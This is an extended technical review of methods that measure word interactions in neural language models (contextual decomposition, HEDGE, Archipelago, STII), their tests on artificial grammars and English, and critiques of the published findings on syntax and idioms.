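Neighbouring words interact more than distant ones and also tend to be closer in the syntax tree, so a correlation between interaction and syntactic distance could simply reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared only pairs separated by the same number of words. They also grouped the pairs by whether the words were open-class, such as nouns and adjectives, or closed-class, such as determiners and prepositions, because closed-class words are more predictable. Within these groups, average interdependence generally fell as syntactic distance grew, and the trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. An earlier version of the study, *Word Interdependence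 Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), found the same pattern using the model's output scores instead of its hidden states.

Both versions plot the result as curves of averages, each based on at least 100 pairs, but give no coefficient for the strength of the relationship. The split into β and γ reproduced the model's output scores with an average error below 0.001 per cent, but this only confirms that the two parts add up to the output. As Saphra and Lopez point out, the algorithm may still assign part of an interaction to a single word, and their measure depends on that assignment.

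They also expected the words of an idiom such as "piece of cake" to be more interdependent than those of "slice of cake", but left testing this for later work.

### Learning from the bottom up

They then asked how an LSTM learns to combine words in this way. They suspected that it learns short phrases first and uses them to learn longer patterns. For example, "either" predicts a later "or", whatever comes between them. If the network learns from the bottom up, it should learn this rule by building on a familiar phrase such as "Socrates is mortal".

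To test this, they generated a million symbols at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 examples of a rule in which an opening symbol is followed by a filler of fixed length and then a closing symbol. The fillers came from a list of 100 phrases, so each appeared ten times within the rule. In one version of the data, the fillers appeared nowhere else. In the other, each filler also occurred 1,000 times outside the rule, often enough for the network to memorise it.

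The network trained with familiar fillers learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but only when the test fillers came from the list. With random fillers, it never learned to predict the closing symbol reliably. It had still learned something about the rule, because when Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, that contribution alone predicted the closing symbol. It did so earlier in training than in the other network. The interdependence of the opening symbol and the filler was also much higher with familiar fillers, and it increased throughout training.

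Saphra and Lopez conclude that the network uses the familiar phrase as a scaffold for the longer rule. They acknowledge that the faster learning may have another explanation, because correcting the large errors from a surprising filler can drown out the weaker signal that links the closing symbol to the opening one. They therefore base their conclusion on interdependence rather than speed. They also caution that real phrases are predictable for reasons other than memorisation, so LSTMs may learn differently from natural language.

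The experiment also weakens the English result. The rule requires no interaction between the opening symbol and the filler, yet familiarity alone made them highly interdependent. Words that are close in a dependency tree often form familiar phrases, such as "trick questions". Saphra and Lopez found no clear relationship between interdependence and the frequency of single words in English. They separated open-class and closed-class words to control for the frequency and predictability of phrases, but this control is rough because it groups familiar pairs of nouns with rare ones. Common phrases may therefore still explain some of the apparent effect of syntax.

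### Building phrase trees from scores

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses phrase scores to build a tree for each prediction. Its method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, works upwards from single words. It selects the highest-scoring groups, tries adding one adjacent word to each, and ranks the enlarged groups by how much the score changed. In "not very good", it first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes the whole phrase negative. For one review that an LSTM had misclassified, the tree gave the right sentiment for "a great ensemble cast" and for a longer negative phrase, and showed an error only where the two phrases joined.

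The change in score includes the added word's own contribution as well as any interaction. If a model always adds 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", attaching "never" to "fails" changes the score by 1.5, even though the words do not interact. The method would therefore build a tree even for a model that only sums the contributions of individual words.

HEDGE, from *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020), instead starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a span in two at the point with the weakest interaction. It measures interaction with the Shapley interaction index, using spans as the players, and saves time by considering only the neighbouring spans as context. It treats the lowest value as the weakest interaction, not the value closest to zero, so it would separate redundant words, whose interaction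 is negative, before unrelated ones.

These trees need not match the grammar of the sentence. In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE identified "waste of good" as the most important phrase, which is not a grammatical unit because "good" belongs with "performance". The phrase may still accurately reflect how the classifier reached a negative label. In HEDGE's main automatic test, removing its highest-scoring words reduced the classifier's confidence more than removing words chosen by other methods. That test used single-word scores, which HEDGE calculates without its interaction index, so it does not show that the trees are right.

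Both methods build phrases only from adjacent words. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build trees of phrases, notes this restriction in HEDGE. In "The dog that chased cats barks", neither method could join "dog" and "barks" without including "that chased cats". Ju and colleagues (2023) removed the restriction, but their search is slow. Saphra and Lopez avoided HEDGE in their experiments because it assumes a hierarchy, yet they cite its results as support for a link between interactions and syntax. Results from a method that can only produce trees of adjacent phrases are poor evidence that the model's interactions form such trees.

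### From LSTMs to transformers

Contextual decomposition is harder to apply to transformers, which have no forget or input gates. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, compared several methods on an LSTM and a BERT model. The table gives the correlation between each method's phrase scores and people's sentiment ratings in the Stanford treebank:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
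|---|---|---|
| Replacing the phrase with padding | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| GradSHAP (additive) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Jin and colleagues attribute the weakness of contextual decomposition to its averaging step. An input of 1 to tanh gets a score of 0.76 if the other input is 0, but 0.48 if the other input is also 1. A phrase's supposedly independent score therefore changes with the rest of the sentence, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring what combining the phrase with other words adds.

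Two methods average a phrase's score over many contexts, so that the score depends less on any one of them. The first, sampling and occlusion, uses a language model to propose replacements for the ten words nearest the phrase, then measures the average drop in output when padding replaces the phrase. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any architecture. The second, sampling and contextual decomposition, follows the calculation through each layer. It does not decompose the softmax functions that transformers use to turn attention scores into weights, so it cannot separate one word's influence on those weights from another's.

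The ratings in the table are people's judgments of phrases, so the correlations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. GradSHAP, an additive method that combines integrated gradients with Shapley values, did nearly as well as the best method on BERT, so a method can agree with these ratings without measuring interactions.

Saphra and Lopez's formula can be used with any method that scores words separately and together, and their comparison of pairs at equal word distance can be used with any network. Singhvi and colleagues later used STII to compare interactions with syntactic distance in transformers. Word distance itself may have a different effect in transformers, because attention can connect "dog" and "barks" directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry information about "dog" through its memory at every word in between. In a masked language model, the vector for a word also depends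 on the words after it, so the later of two words is no longer the obvious place to measure their interaction.

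## Recovering known grammars from trained models

When a network's interactions do not match the grammar of a sentence, either the network does not use that grammar or the method measures the interactions badly. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in English because nobody knows which interactions a language model needs. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained small networks on artificial languages with known rules. They argue that a network that classifies every string correctly must have learned the rules, so a faithful method should find that the strongest interactions are between the symbols that the rules connect.

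Each network had to distinguish well-formed strings from copies with a small error. The networks were one-layer LSTMs with 20 hidden units. They were trained on 80 per cent of the strings and reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training strings and the rest. Jumelet and Zuidema report that transformers gave similar results.

### Average relative rank

For each symbol, the researchers rank its interactions with all the other symbols in the string and check how high the correct partner comes:

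relative rank of j for i = number of i's partners that score lower than j / (number of i's partners − 1)

In the string "[()()]", the last bracket closes the first. If the first bracket's interactions with the other five are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in order, the correct partner scores 0.4 and three of the other four brackets score lower, so its relative rank is 3/4 = 0.75. The average relative rank is the mean of these values over all the pairs that the grammar connects. It is about 0.5 for random scores and 1 if the correct partner always scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so a method can reach 1 even if the correct partners score only slightly higher than the other brackets.

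### Group ablation and Archipelago

Besides STII, the Shapley interaction index and second derivatives, the study tested two methods that score a whole group of features. Group ablation removes two features together and measures the drop in output:

group ablation of i and j = v(N) − v(N without i and j)

This drop also contains the separate effects of the two features. If δᵢⱼ is their interaction when all other features are present, the same score equals

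leave-one-out score of i + leave-one-out score of j − δᵢⱼ

This is why both of the earlier "never fails" models score 2, one as 4 + 3 − 5 and the other as 1.5 + 0.5 − 0. The formula subtracts the interaction, so two words that work together score lower than the sum of their leave-one-out scores.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which finds features that interact and then scores them as a group. To find them, it calculates the interaction of each pair twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them replaced by the baseline, and averages the squares of the two values. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if "not" interacts with "very" and "very" interacts with "bad", the three words form one group. The group's score is the model's output with every other feature at the baseline, minus its output with all features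 at the baseline.

Tsang and colleagues use different measures for the two steps because negative words that overlap, such as "bad" and "awful", have a positive interaction. Archipelago gives such a pair a negative score, but this score, like group ablation, includes the words' separate effects. The method is fast because it examines only two contexts per pair, but it can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are present and some are absent. Tsang and colleagues assume that this is unlikely in large groups.

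### Two identical symbols

In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. "Aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not. Jumelet and Zuidema used 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, with an alphabet of three letters. Only the first two symbols should interact. As baselines, the researchers used either zeros or complete strings drawn from the data, averaging the scores over many such strings. The average relative ranks were:

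| Method | No baseline | Zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | – | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | – | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| STII | – | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Hessian | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Hessian times input | 0.66 | – | – | – |

An ideal network that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others helps explain some of these numbers. Suppose the input begins with "aa" and the baseline with "bb". Replacing only one "a" with "b" breaks the rule, but replacing both does not, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. No other pair interacts, which is why the Shapley-based indices find the right pair.

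Archipelago puts "aa" into the baseline string and measures the change in output. If the baseline begins with "bb", the output is 1 before and after, so the correct pair scores 0, no more than irrelevant symbols do. If the baseline begins with "bc", the output rises from 0 to 1. This fits Archipelago's scores of 0.24 and 1.00.

The perfect score for group ablation is harder to explain. Replacing "aa" with "bb" leaves the output at 1, so the correct pair should score 0. Replacing the first "a" and an irrelevant symbol breaks the rule, so that pair should score 1. With well-formed baselines, the printed formula should therefore rank the correct pair last, not first. Ranking the scores in reverse order would explain the 1.00, but the paper does not mention this.

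### Matching brackets

The second language, Dyck-2, has round and square brackets that must be correctly nested, as in "([])". Jumelet and Zuidema generated 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets and corrupted them by changing one bracket to any other. A faithful method should give each bracket its strongest interaction with its matching bracket.

They replaced the missing brackets with zeros, with brackets of the other type, or with samples from the data. They drew the samples independently for each position, drew them together for all the missing positions, or chose them to fit the remaining brackets.

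| Method | Zeros | Other type | Sampled separately | Sampled together | Sampled in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – | – |

With the same network and strings, changing the baseline moves STII from near chance to near perfection. The string "[()]" shows why, given an ideal network that outputs 1 for well-nested strings and 0 otherwise. Changing the type of one bracket breaks its match and makes the output 0, while changing its partner as well restores the match and returns the output to 1. The output therefore depends on which brackets belong together, and STII gives each matching pair a score of 4/3 and every other pair 1/3.

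Replacing symbols with zeros leaves gaps in the strings, and the training data contained no strings with gaps. Suppose the network rejects every string with a gap. Its output is then 1 for the complete string and 0 for everything else, and STII gives all six pairs the same score of 1/6. These scores reveal nothing about the rule, even though the network applies it perfectly to complete strings. A real LSTM will respond less uniformly to gaps, but its responses may have nothing to do with brackets. An interaction method can recover a rule only if some of the altered inputs satisfy the rule and others break it in ways the network can detect.

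The same example suggests why Archipelago does badly even with the better baseline. In both contexts it examines, matching brackets have an interaction of 2 and all other pairs have an interaction of 1. Unless a threshold excludes the weaker pairs, Archipelago merges the whole string into one group and cannot tell the pairs apart.

A third language consisted of palindromes whose second half is in capital letters, such as "abBA". STII scored 0.472 with zeros as the baseline, 0.921 with other letters that preserved the palindrome, and 0.999 with well-formed strings. So the best baseline for brackets was not the best for palindromes. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the right interactions, which is true for brackets and palindromes but not for the first language, where each method scored 1.00 with one of the baselines.

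### How much the perfect scores prove

The baselines that work best for brackets rely on some of the structure that attribution is meant to recover, because a researcher has to know which opening and closing brackets match in order to swap bracket types and keep the string well-formed. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that it is unclear what the equivalent baseline would be for English.

Sampling in context needs no such rule, but the samples come from data in which brackets match. As the earlier example with correlated features showed, this kind of sampling can produce interactions even for a model that only adds its inputs. Part of the score of 0.991 may reflect the data rather than the network. Running the same method on a network that has not learned to match brackets would show how much of the score comes from the data, but the study reports no such control.

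A network could also reach perfect accuracy on the bracket task by counting brackets of each type, without tracking how they nest. Counting is enough because changing one bracket always leaves at least one type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

The interaction scores are evidence against this shortcut. In "(())", a network that only counted would treat both closing brackets alike, so the first bracket would interact equally with both. A perfect average rank with swapped brackets suggests that the LSTM tracked the nesting. But accuracy was supposed to establish what the network had learned, so that the methods could be tested against it. For brackets, accuracy alone does not establish this, so the test relies partly on the methods it is meant to evaluate. The first language avoids this problem, because counting does not reveal whether its first two symbols are identical.

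### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a masked language model, after training it further on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. The model's judgments had a Matthews correlation of 0.697 with the correct labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers left out sentences containing words that RoBERTa splits into pieces, so that every token matched a word in the dependency tree. They also left out sentences of more than 14 tokens, so that they could compute the Shapley-based indices exactly, which requires evaluating up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets of words per sentence. About 60 per cent of the validation sentences remained. For each word except the root of the tree, they ranked its interaction with its parent (the word it depends on) among its interactions with all other words.

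| Method | Zeros | Padding | Words sampled separately | Words sampled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| STII | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The study omits Archipelago because several words can share a parent, and merging them into one group would hide the individual links. It also omits the plain Hessian because it would have taken too much computation.

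Most of the scores are well above 0.5, which Jumelet and Zuidema interpret as strong alignment between interactions and dependency structure. A baseline of zeros, which worked badly for brackets, gave some of the best results, and they infer that zeros are a better neutral value in RoBERTa's embedding space. This inference assumes that a better baseline produces closer agreement with the dependency tree, but nobody knows how far RoBERTa uses the tree. A baseline could raise the agreement without making the interaction scores more faithful, and Jumelet and Zuidema advise against strong claims about faithfulness in English.

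Group ablation performed at chance when it replaced words with sampled ones, possibly because a random word makes a sentence unacceptable in almost any position. Replacing any two words would then cause about the same drop, and the ranking would be mostly noise.

The researchers also checked whether the model was more likely to accept a sentence when its interactions followed the tree. The rank correlation was only 0.14 (p = 0.036), and they conclude that this structure only partly drives the model's judgement. Even this weak correlation may not come from the model, because a parser is more likely to produce an unreliable tree for an ungrammatical sentence.

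### Parents, neighbours and important words

Many words are next to their parents in the tree, as "the" is often next to its noun, so strong interactions between neighbouring words would match the tree even if the model did not use syntax. Jumelet and Zuidema do not report a control for word distance, such as Saphra and Lopez's comparison of pairs that are the same number of words apart.

Their own example shows how much this could matter. For "I mixed the sugar into the butter", group ablation with padding had an average relative rank of 0.93, which they present as a high score. The table below replaces the interactions with two rankings that contain no information about them. The first ranks each word's partners by nearness, and tied partners share the average rank. The second assumes an additive model and ranks partners by invented importance scores, in the order "mixed", "sugar", "butter",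 "into", "I" and the two articles.

| Word | Parent | Ranked by nearness | Ranked by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| the (first) | sugar | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| sugar | mixed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| into | mixed | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| the (second) | butter | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| butter | into | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | | **0.72** | **0.83** |

For one sentence, nearness alone gives 0.72, close to STII's average of 0.741 with zeros. The nearness average for the whole dataset may differ, but it can be calculated from the parse trees alone. Until someone compares the methods with that average, scoring above 0.5 is not enough to show that they have found syntax.

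The importance column is a particular problem for group ablation. Parents are often verbs and nouns, and removing one may damage a sentence more than removing an article. Group ablation includes the partner's own effect, so it can rank these words highly even if they don't interact with the other word. STII would give every pair in the additive model a score of 0, so its results are better evidence that RoBERTa combines words with their parents. If the researchers ranked group ablation scores in reverse, as the first artificial language suggests, then 0.757 would mean that removing a word together with its parent did less damage than removing it with most other words.

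For group ablation with padding, agreement with the tree fell as sentences got longer, with a rank correlation of −0.38. The decline needs a different explanation from the one Jumelet and Zuidema give, which is that a longer sentence has more words that could outrank the parent. Relative rank already adjusts for the number of words, and random scores average 0.5 at any length.

Nearness alone could make agreement either rise or fall with sentence length. If scores depend only on nearness, a parent next to a mid-sentence word has a relative rank of 0.83 in a five-word sentence and 0.96 in a 14-word one, which should make agreement rise with length. But longer sentences also leave room for more distant parents, which would lower it. The correlation between agreement and length therefore does not settle whether the methods found syntax or proximity.

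### The attribution generalisation problem

Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "attribution generalisation problem" for the difficulty of extending a guarantee of faithfulness from a small, controlled setting to a large language model. They offer two explanations for the gap between their results on artificial languages and on English. Success on the former may not predict success on the latter, or the methods may work but RoBERTa may use dependency structure less than expected. They cannot choose between these explanations without knowing which interactions RoBERTa relies on.

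Across the ten combinations of method and baseline that appear in both the bracket test and the English test, the rank correlation between the published scores is −0.55. This points to more than a weak relationship, with combinations that did better on brackets tending to do worse on English. Ten related results are too few for a precise estimate, but they don't support choosing a method by its performance on brackets. The comparison leaves out the two baselines that worked best for brackets. Swapping types has no English equivalent, and the researchers left sampling in context for later work, though they suggested that a masked language model could supply the words.

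Making the artificial language more like English can narrow the gap. In *Transparency at the Source* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema derived a grammar with about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences from books. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained small language models on them. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each word. For predicting the next word, the lowest possible value was 183.1, and a small GPT-2 model reached 192.8.

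The generated sentences are less natural than the originals, because the grammar loses some of the connections between word meanings. Near-optimal performance is also a weaker guarantee than perfect accuracy, since the model may have missed or approximated some of the rules. The study tested whether the models' internal vectors encoded parts of speech, but did not test interaction methods.

In his doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) still describes the transfer to natural language as an open question. As a next step, he proposes testing interaction methods on the larger grammar and varying the grammar's complexity to see how faithfulness changes as models learn the language less perfectly. He also writes that focusing on interactions "may have been suboptimal". Methods that examine a network's components directly have advanced since he began the study in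 2021, and he suggests that they may have less severe problems with faithfulness.

Other researchers have built tests with known answers. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known, including models with feature interactions, and specifies what scores a good attribution method should give. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses real sentences but covers only subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines which word should matter. Both evaluate attribution scores for features rather than the pairwise interactions in the CoLA study, so they do not show which interaction method to trust on English.

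Agreement between methods cannot replace such tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, then changed those features directly to measure their effects on sentiment classification. The attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. The similar CoLA scores of STII and the Shapley interaction index are therefore weak evidence that either is faithful, especially since both average the same kind of interaction over different contexts.

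## Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Jumelet and Zuidema's English test used a RoBERTa model they had trained to judge sentences, and did not control for the distance between words. Singhvi and colleagues tested whether two tokens interact more strongly if they are close in the dependency tree or belong to the same multiword expression. They measured interactions in two general language models, GPT-2 (autoregressive) and BERT (masked), while the models predicted words. To control for distance, they compared only pairs of tokens in the same relative positions, similar to what Saphra and Lopez had done for LSTMs.

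Singhvi and colleagues took sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that Saphra and Lopez also used, and cut each one off after 20 tokens. They used the spaCy parser to produce dependency trees and a tagger called AMALGrAM to mark multiword expressions. Because 20 tokens have 1,048,576 subsets, they estimated the interactions by permutation sampling, which adds the tokens in many random orders.

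### The measure and its printed formulas

The output of a language model is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a pair of words has a separate interaction for each possible prediction. Singhvi and colleagues combine these into one score. They take the length of the list of interactions (written ‖ ‖) and divide it by the length of the output for the whole sequence:

STII(A, B) = ‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖

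They define φ as the Shapley value, but the formula does not work with that definition. Adding an empty set of words never changes the output, so φ(∅) is 0 and the formula divides by 0. Their description of the denominator, as the norm of the entire sequence with nothing removed, shows what they must mean. φ(A) has to be the output with A removed:

STII(A, B) = ‖v(N) − v(N without A) − v(N without B) + v(N without A and B)‖ / ‖v(N)‖

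The numerator is now the ordinary pairwise interaction in one context, with all the other words present. The researchers sampled permutations, so they presumably also averaged over other contexts, as standard STII does, but they do not show that average.

The second slip is in the formula for the Shapley value itself. The correct weight for a set S of other tokens is

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! = 1 / [ n × C(n − 1, |S|) ]

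For a single token, the paper gives the weight as C(n − 1, |S|), which is the inverse of the correct weight apart from a factor of n. In a 20-token sentence, a set of nine other tokens should have 92,378 times less weight than the empty set, because there are 92,378 such sets. The printed formula reverses this ratio, so a token that always adds 1 to the output would have a Shapley value of about 35 billion instead of 1. The error may not have affected the results, because permutation sampling doesn't use the weight. Random orders already produce sets of each size with the right frequency. An earlier version of the paper has the correct formula.

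Taking the length of the list discards the signs of the interactions, so the score, like Saphra and Lopez's, cannot distinguish words that have an effect only in combination from redundant words, either of which would have the same effect alone. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and two context words together raise the probability of the first token from 0.1 to 0.9. If each word alone leaves it at 0.1, the interactions are 0.8 for the first token and −0.8 for the second. If each word alone raises it to 0.9, the interactions are −0.8 and 0.8. The score is 1.25 in both cases.

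Random error also raises the score, since errors in either direction add to the length of the list. Even a pair with no interaction would get a positive score when a limited number of orders is sampled, and the paper does not report how many were sampled.

The researchers used probabilities instead of the model's raw scores, or logits, to make different sentences comparable. However, softmax, the function that converts logits to probabilities, is nonlinear. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log odds of one token over its only competitor. The token's probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, even though the words' effects on the logits are additive. Some of the measured interaction may therefore come from softmax rather than from how the network combines words.

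### Distance between words

Two distances affect the score. The pair distance is the number of positions from one token to the other. The prediction distance is the number of positions from the predicted token to the nearer of the two. If GPT-2 is predicting "loudly" in "The dog that chased cats barks loudly" and each word is one token, "dog" and "barks" have a pair distance of 4 and a prediction distance of 1.

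In both models, the average interaction fell steadily as either distance grew from 1 to 6. The averages ranged from roughly 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.28 for BERT. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, in which each word contributes separately.

The decline alone doesn't support this conclusion, because distant words usually have less influence of any kind. Suppose two nearby words each change the output by 0.4 separately and have an interaction of 0.2, while two distant words each change it by 0.04 and have an interaction of 0.02. The second interaction is ten times smaller, but it is the same share of the words' separate effects. Singhvi and colleagues divide each interaction by the size of the whole output, which doesn't correct for this. To show that a model handles distant words more additively, they would have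 had to divide by the two words' separate effects.

The lower scores for BERT have a similar explanation. BERT sees the words on both sides of the one it predicts, while GPT-2 sees only the words before it. With more context available, removing any two words may matter less.

### Syntactic distance

Because distance has a clear effect, the researchers sorted the pairs into 20 cells, one for each combination of pair distance (1 to 4) and prediction distance (1 to 5). Within each cell, they calculated the rank correlation between interaction and syntactic distance. "Dog" and "barks" are in the cell for distances 4 and 1 when GPT-2 predicts "loudly". "The" and "cats" are in the same cell when it predicts "barks", but they are three links apart in the tree instead of one. If interactions follow syntax, "dog" and "barks" should interact more strongly, and the correlation should be negative.

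Singhvi and colleagues report only cells with a significant correlation (p < 0.05) and at least one pair of directly linked words:

| | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reported, out of 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Negative correlations | 15 | 5 |
| Positive correlations | 0 | 5 |
| Range | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.09 to 0.04 |

They describe the relation in GPT-2 as a strong correlation and conclude that the model encodes syntactic structure in its nonlinear interactions. The sign is consistent, but the relation is very weak. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variance in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is 0.8 per cent for the strongest correlation, −0.09, and averages 0.5 per cent over the 15 cells. If two pairs of tokens from the same cell had different syntactic distances, the pair closer in the tree would have the stronger interaction about 52 or 53 times in 100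 (assuming roughly normal data), compared with 50 by chance.

Correlations this small can be significant because the dataset is large. A correlation of −0.05 reaches p < 0.05 with about 1,500 independent pairs, and BERT's smallest correlations, of 0.02, do so with nearly 10,000. The 15 cells are not independent, because one word pair can appear in all five cells of a row. "Dog" and "barks", for example, keep the same syntactic distance and pair distance whichever later word GPT-2 predicts.

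Sampling error could hide part of a real relation, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher than published. Factors other than syntax could also create a relation. The example above compares a noun and its verb with an article and a noun, and the article probably matters less to the prediction regardless of syntax. Saphra and Lopez partly controlled for this by separating open-class from closed-class words, but Singhvi and colleagues did not. They also did not remove multiword expressions, whose words are often directly linked in the tree and interacted strongly in the idiom test.

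The mixed result for BERT is also hard to interpret. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that masked models may handle word positions in less intuitive ways. Another possibility is that each cell averages over different arrangements of the tokens. With a pair distance of 2 and a prediction distance of 1, GPT-2's two tokens must both come before the predicted one, while BERT's could both come before it, both come after it, or be one on each side. If syntax has different effects in these three arrangements, the average effect could have either sign.

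When a word is split into pieces, the pieces count as having a syntactic distance of 0, which may also matter. If these pieces interact weakly with each other in BERT, as they did in another masked model the researchers tested, they make its correlations more positive.

BERT may contain information about syntax even if the correlation is weak. Singhvi and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered syntactic distance from the vectors of both kinds of model using probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from another network's hidden vectors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual probe for syntax, which transforms the word vectors so that the squared distance between two of them approximates the number of grammatical links between the words. A probe can show that the information is present, but the model may not use it to make predictions.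 Interactions measure how words jointly affect a prediction, which they could do even if the model has not identified a grammatical link between them.

### Earlier versions with the opposite result

Two earlier versions of the study drew the opposite conclusion about the two types of model. According to the 2023 workshop version, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, interactions in masked models depended on syntactic distance, while autoregressive models relied more on how recent a word was. In the 2024 version, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi and colleagues again found that syntax mattered more in BERT than in GPT-2. The 2024 and 2025 versions used the same two models, the same dataset, the same parser and the same rules for including a cell, but other details changed:

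| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Replacement for removed tokens | Padding token | Not stated |
| Estimation | An approximation based on STII, with no sampling method named | Permutation sampling |
| Printed Shapley weight | Correct | Inverse |
| Significant correlations in GPT-2 | All negative | All negative |
| Significant correlations in BERT | All negative, and stronger than in GPT-2 | Half negative, half positive |
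| Model with the clearer syntactic pattern | BERT | GPT-2 |

The 2025 paper does not mention the reversal. Any of these changes could have caused it, or a change in the code that neither version describes. Finding the cause would require rerunning the same code, changing one setting at a time.

The researchers found explanations that fitted their results in both versions. In 2024, they suggested that interactions gave BERT a syntactic alternative to the sense of distance built into autoregressive models. In 2025, they used almost the same wording for GPT-2 and cited the same study of how autoregressive models learn word positions. They also cited Saphra and Lopez's LSTM results both times, first as a reason to expect negative correlations and later to support the idea that autoregressive models handle syntax more consistently. That the 2025 result fits earlier research is therefore weak evidence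 that this version is the right one.

The negative sign for GPT-2 appears in both versions, so it is much more secure than the comparison between the models. Even without the reversal, comparing one model of each type could not show that the training task causes the difference, because GPT-2 and BERT also differ in their vocabularies and training texts. BERT's training data included English Wikipedia, the source of WikiText-2, while OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training data.

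The choice of replacement token matters because, as Jumelet and Zuidema's tests showed, the baseline can greatly change an interaction score. The 2025 version specifies silence as the replacement in its speech experiments but gives none for text. The 2024 version names the padding token, but GPT-2's tokenizer has none by default, so it is unclear what replaced the words in GPT-2's input. Programmers often use GPT-2's end-of-text marker instead. This marker separated documents in training, so placing it in the middle of a sentence may lead the model to disregard the earlier words. BERT has a padding token, but it normally occurs only at the end of an input, where the model ignores it. If Singhvi and colleagues used these two tokens, they compared the models under different kinds of disruption.

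### Idioms

The idiom experiment compares token pairs from the same multiword expression with all token pairs at the same pair distance and prediction distance. A model that has learned an idiom such as "break a leg" should combine the idiom's words nonlinearly.

In the 2025 version, Singhvi and colleagues found stronger interactions within multiword expressions in both GPT-2 and BERT at every distance they tested. The difference was larger when the model was predicting a nearby token. They call the difference significant, but they present it as curves and do not name a statistical test or state the effect size.

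Words that often occur together might interact strongly just because the sequence is familiar. To check this, the researchers used the tagger's distinction between strong and weak expressions. In a strong expression, such as "close call", the words have meanings specific to that phrase. In a weak expression, such as "near miss", the words form a common sequence but keep their usual meanings. Interactions were strongest in strong expressions, followed by weak expressions and then the average pair.

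If frequent co-occurrence fully explained the scores, equally frequent strong and weak expressions should have scored the same. The difference between them therefore counts against a purely statistical explanation and in favour of one based on meaning. It also helps to rule out grammar, since "close call" and "near miss" both consist of an adjective and a noun. However, Singhvi and colleagues do not report matching the two groups for frequency, grammatical structure or number of words. They assume, from the definition of weak expressions, that the two types have similar distributions. If strong expressions are more fixed or more common in Wikipedia than weak ones, familiarity could explain part of the difference.

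The line between the types is not always clear. The paper explains "near miss" as an event that was nearly a miss, but in ordinary use it means a miss that was nearly a hit. The tagger has to make such distinctions automatically, and the strong and weak labels come from a corpus of social web text. The paper does not report the tagger's accuracy on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

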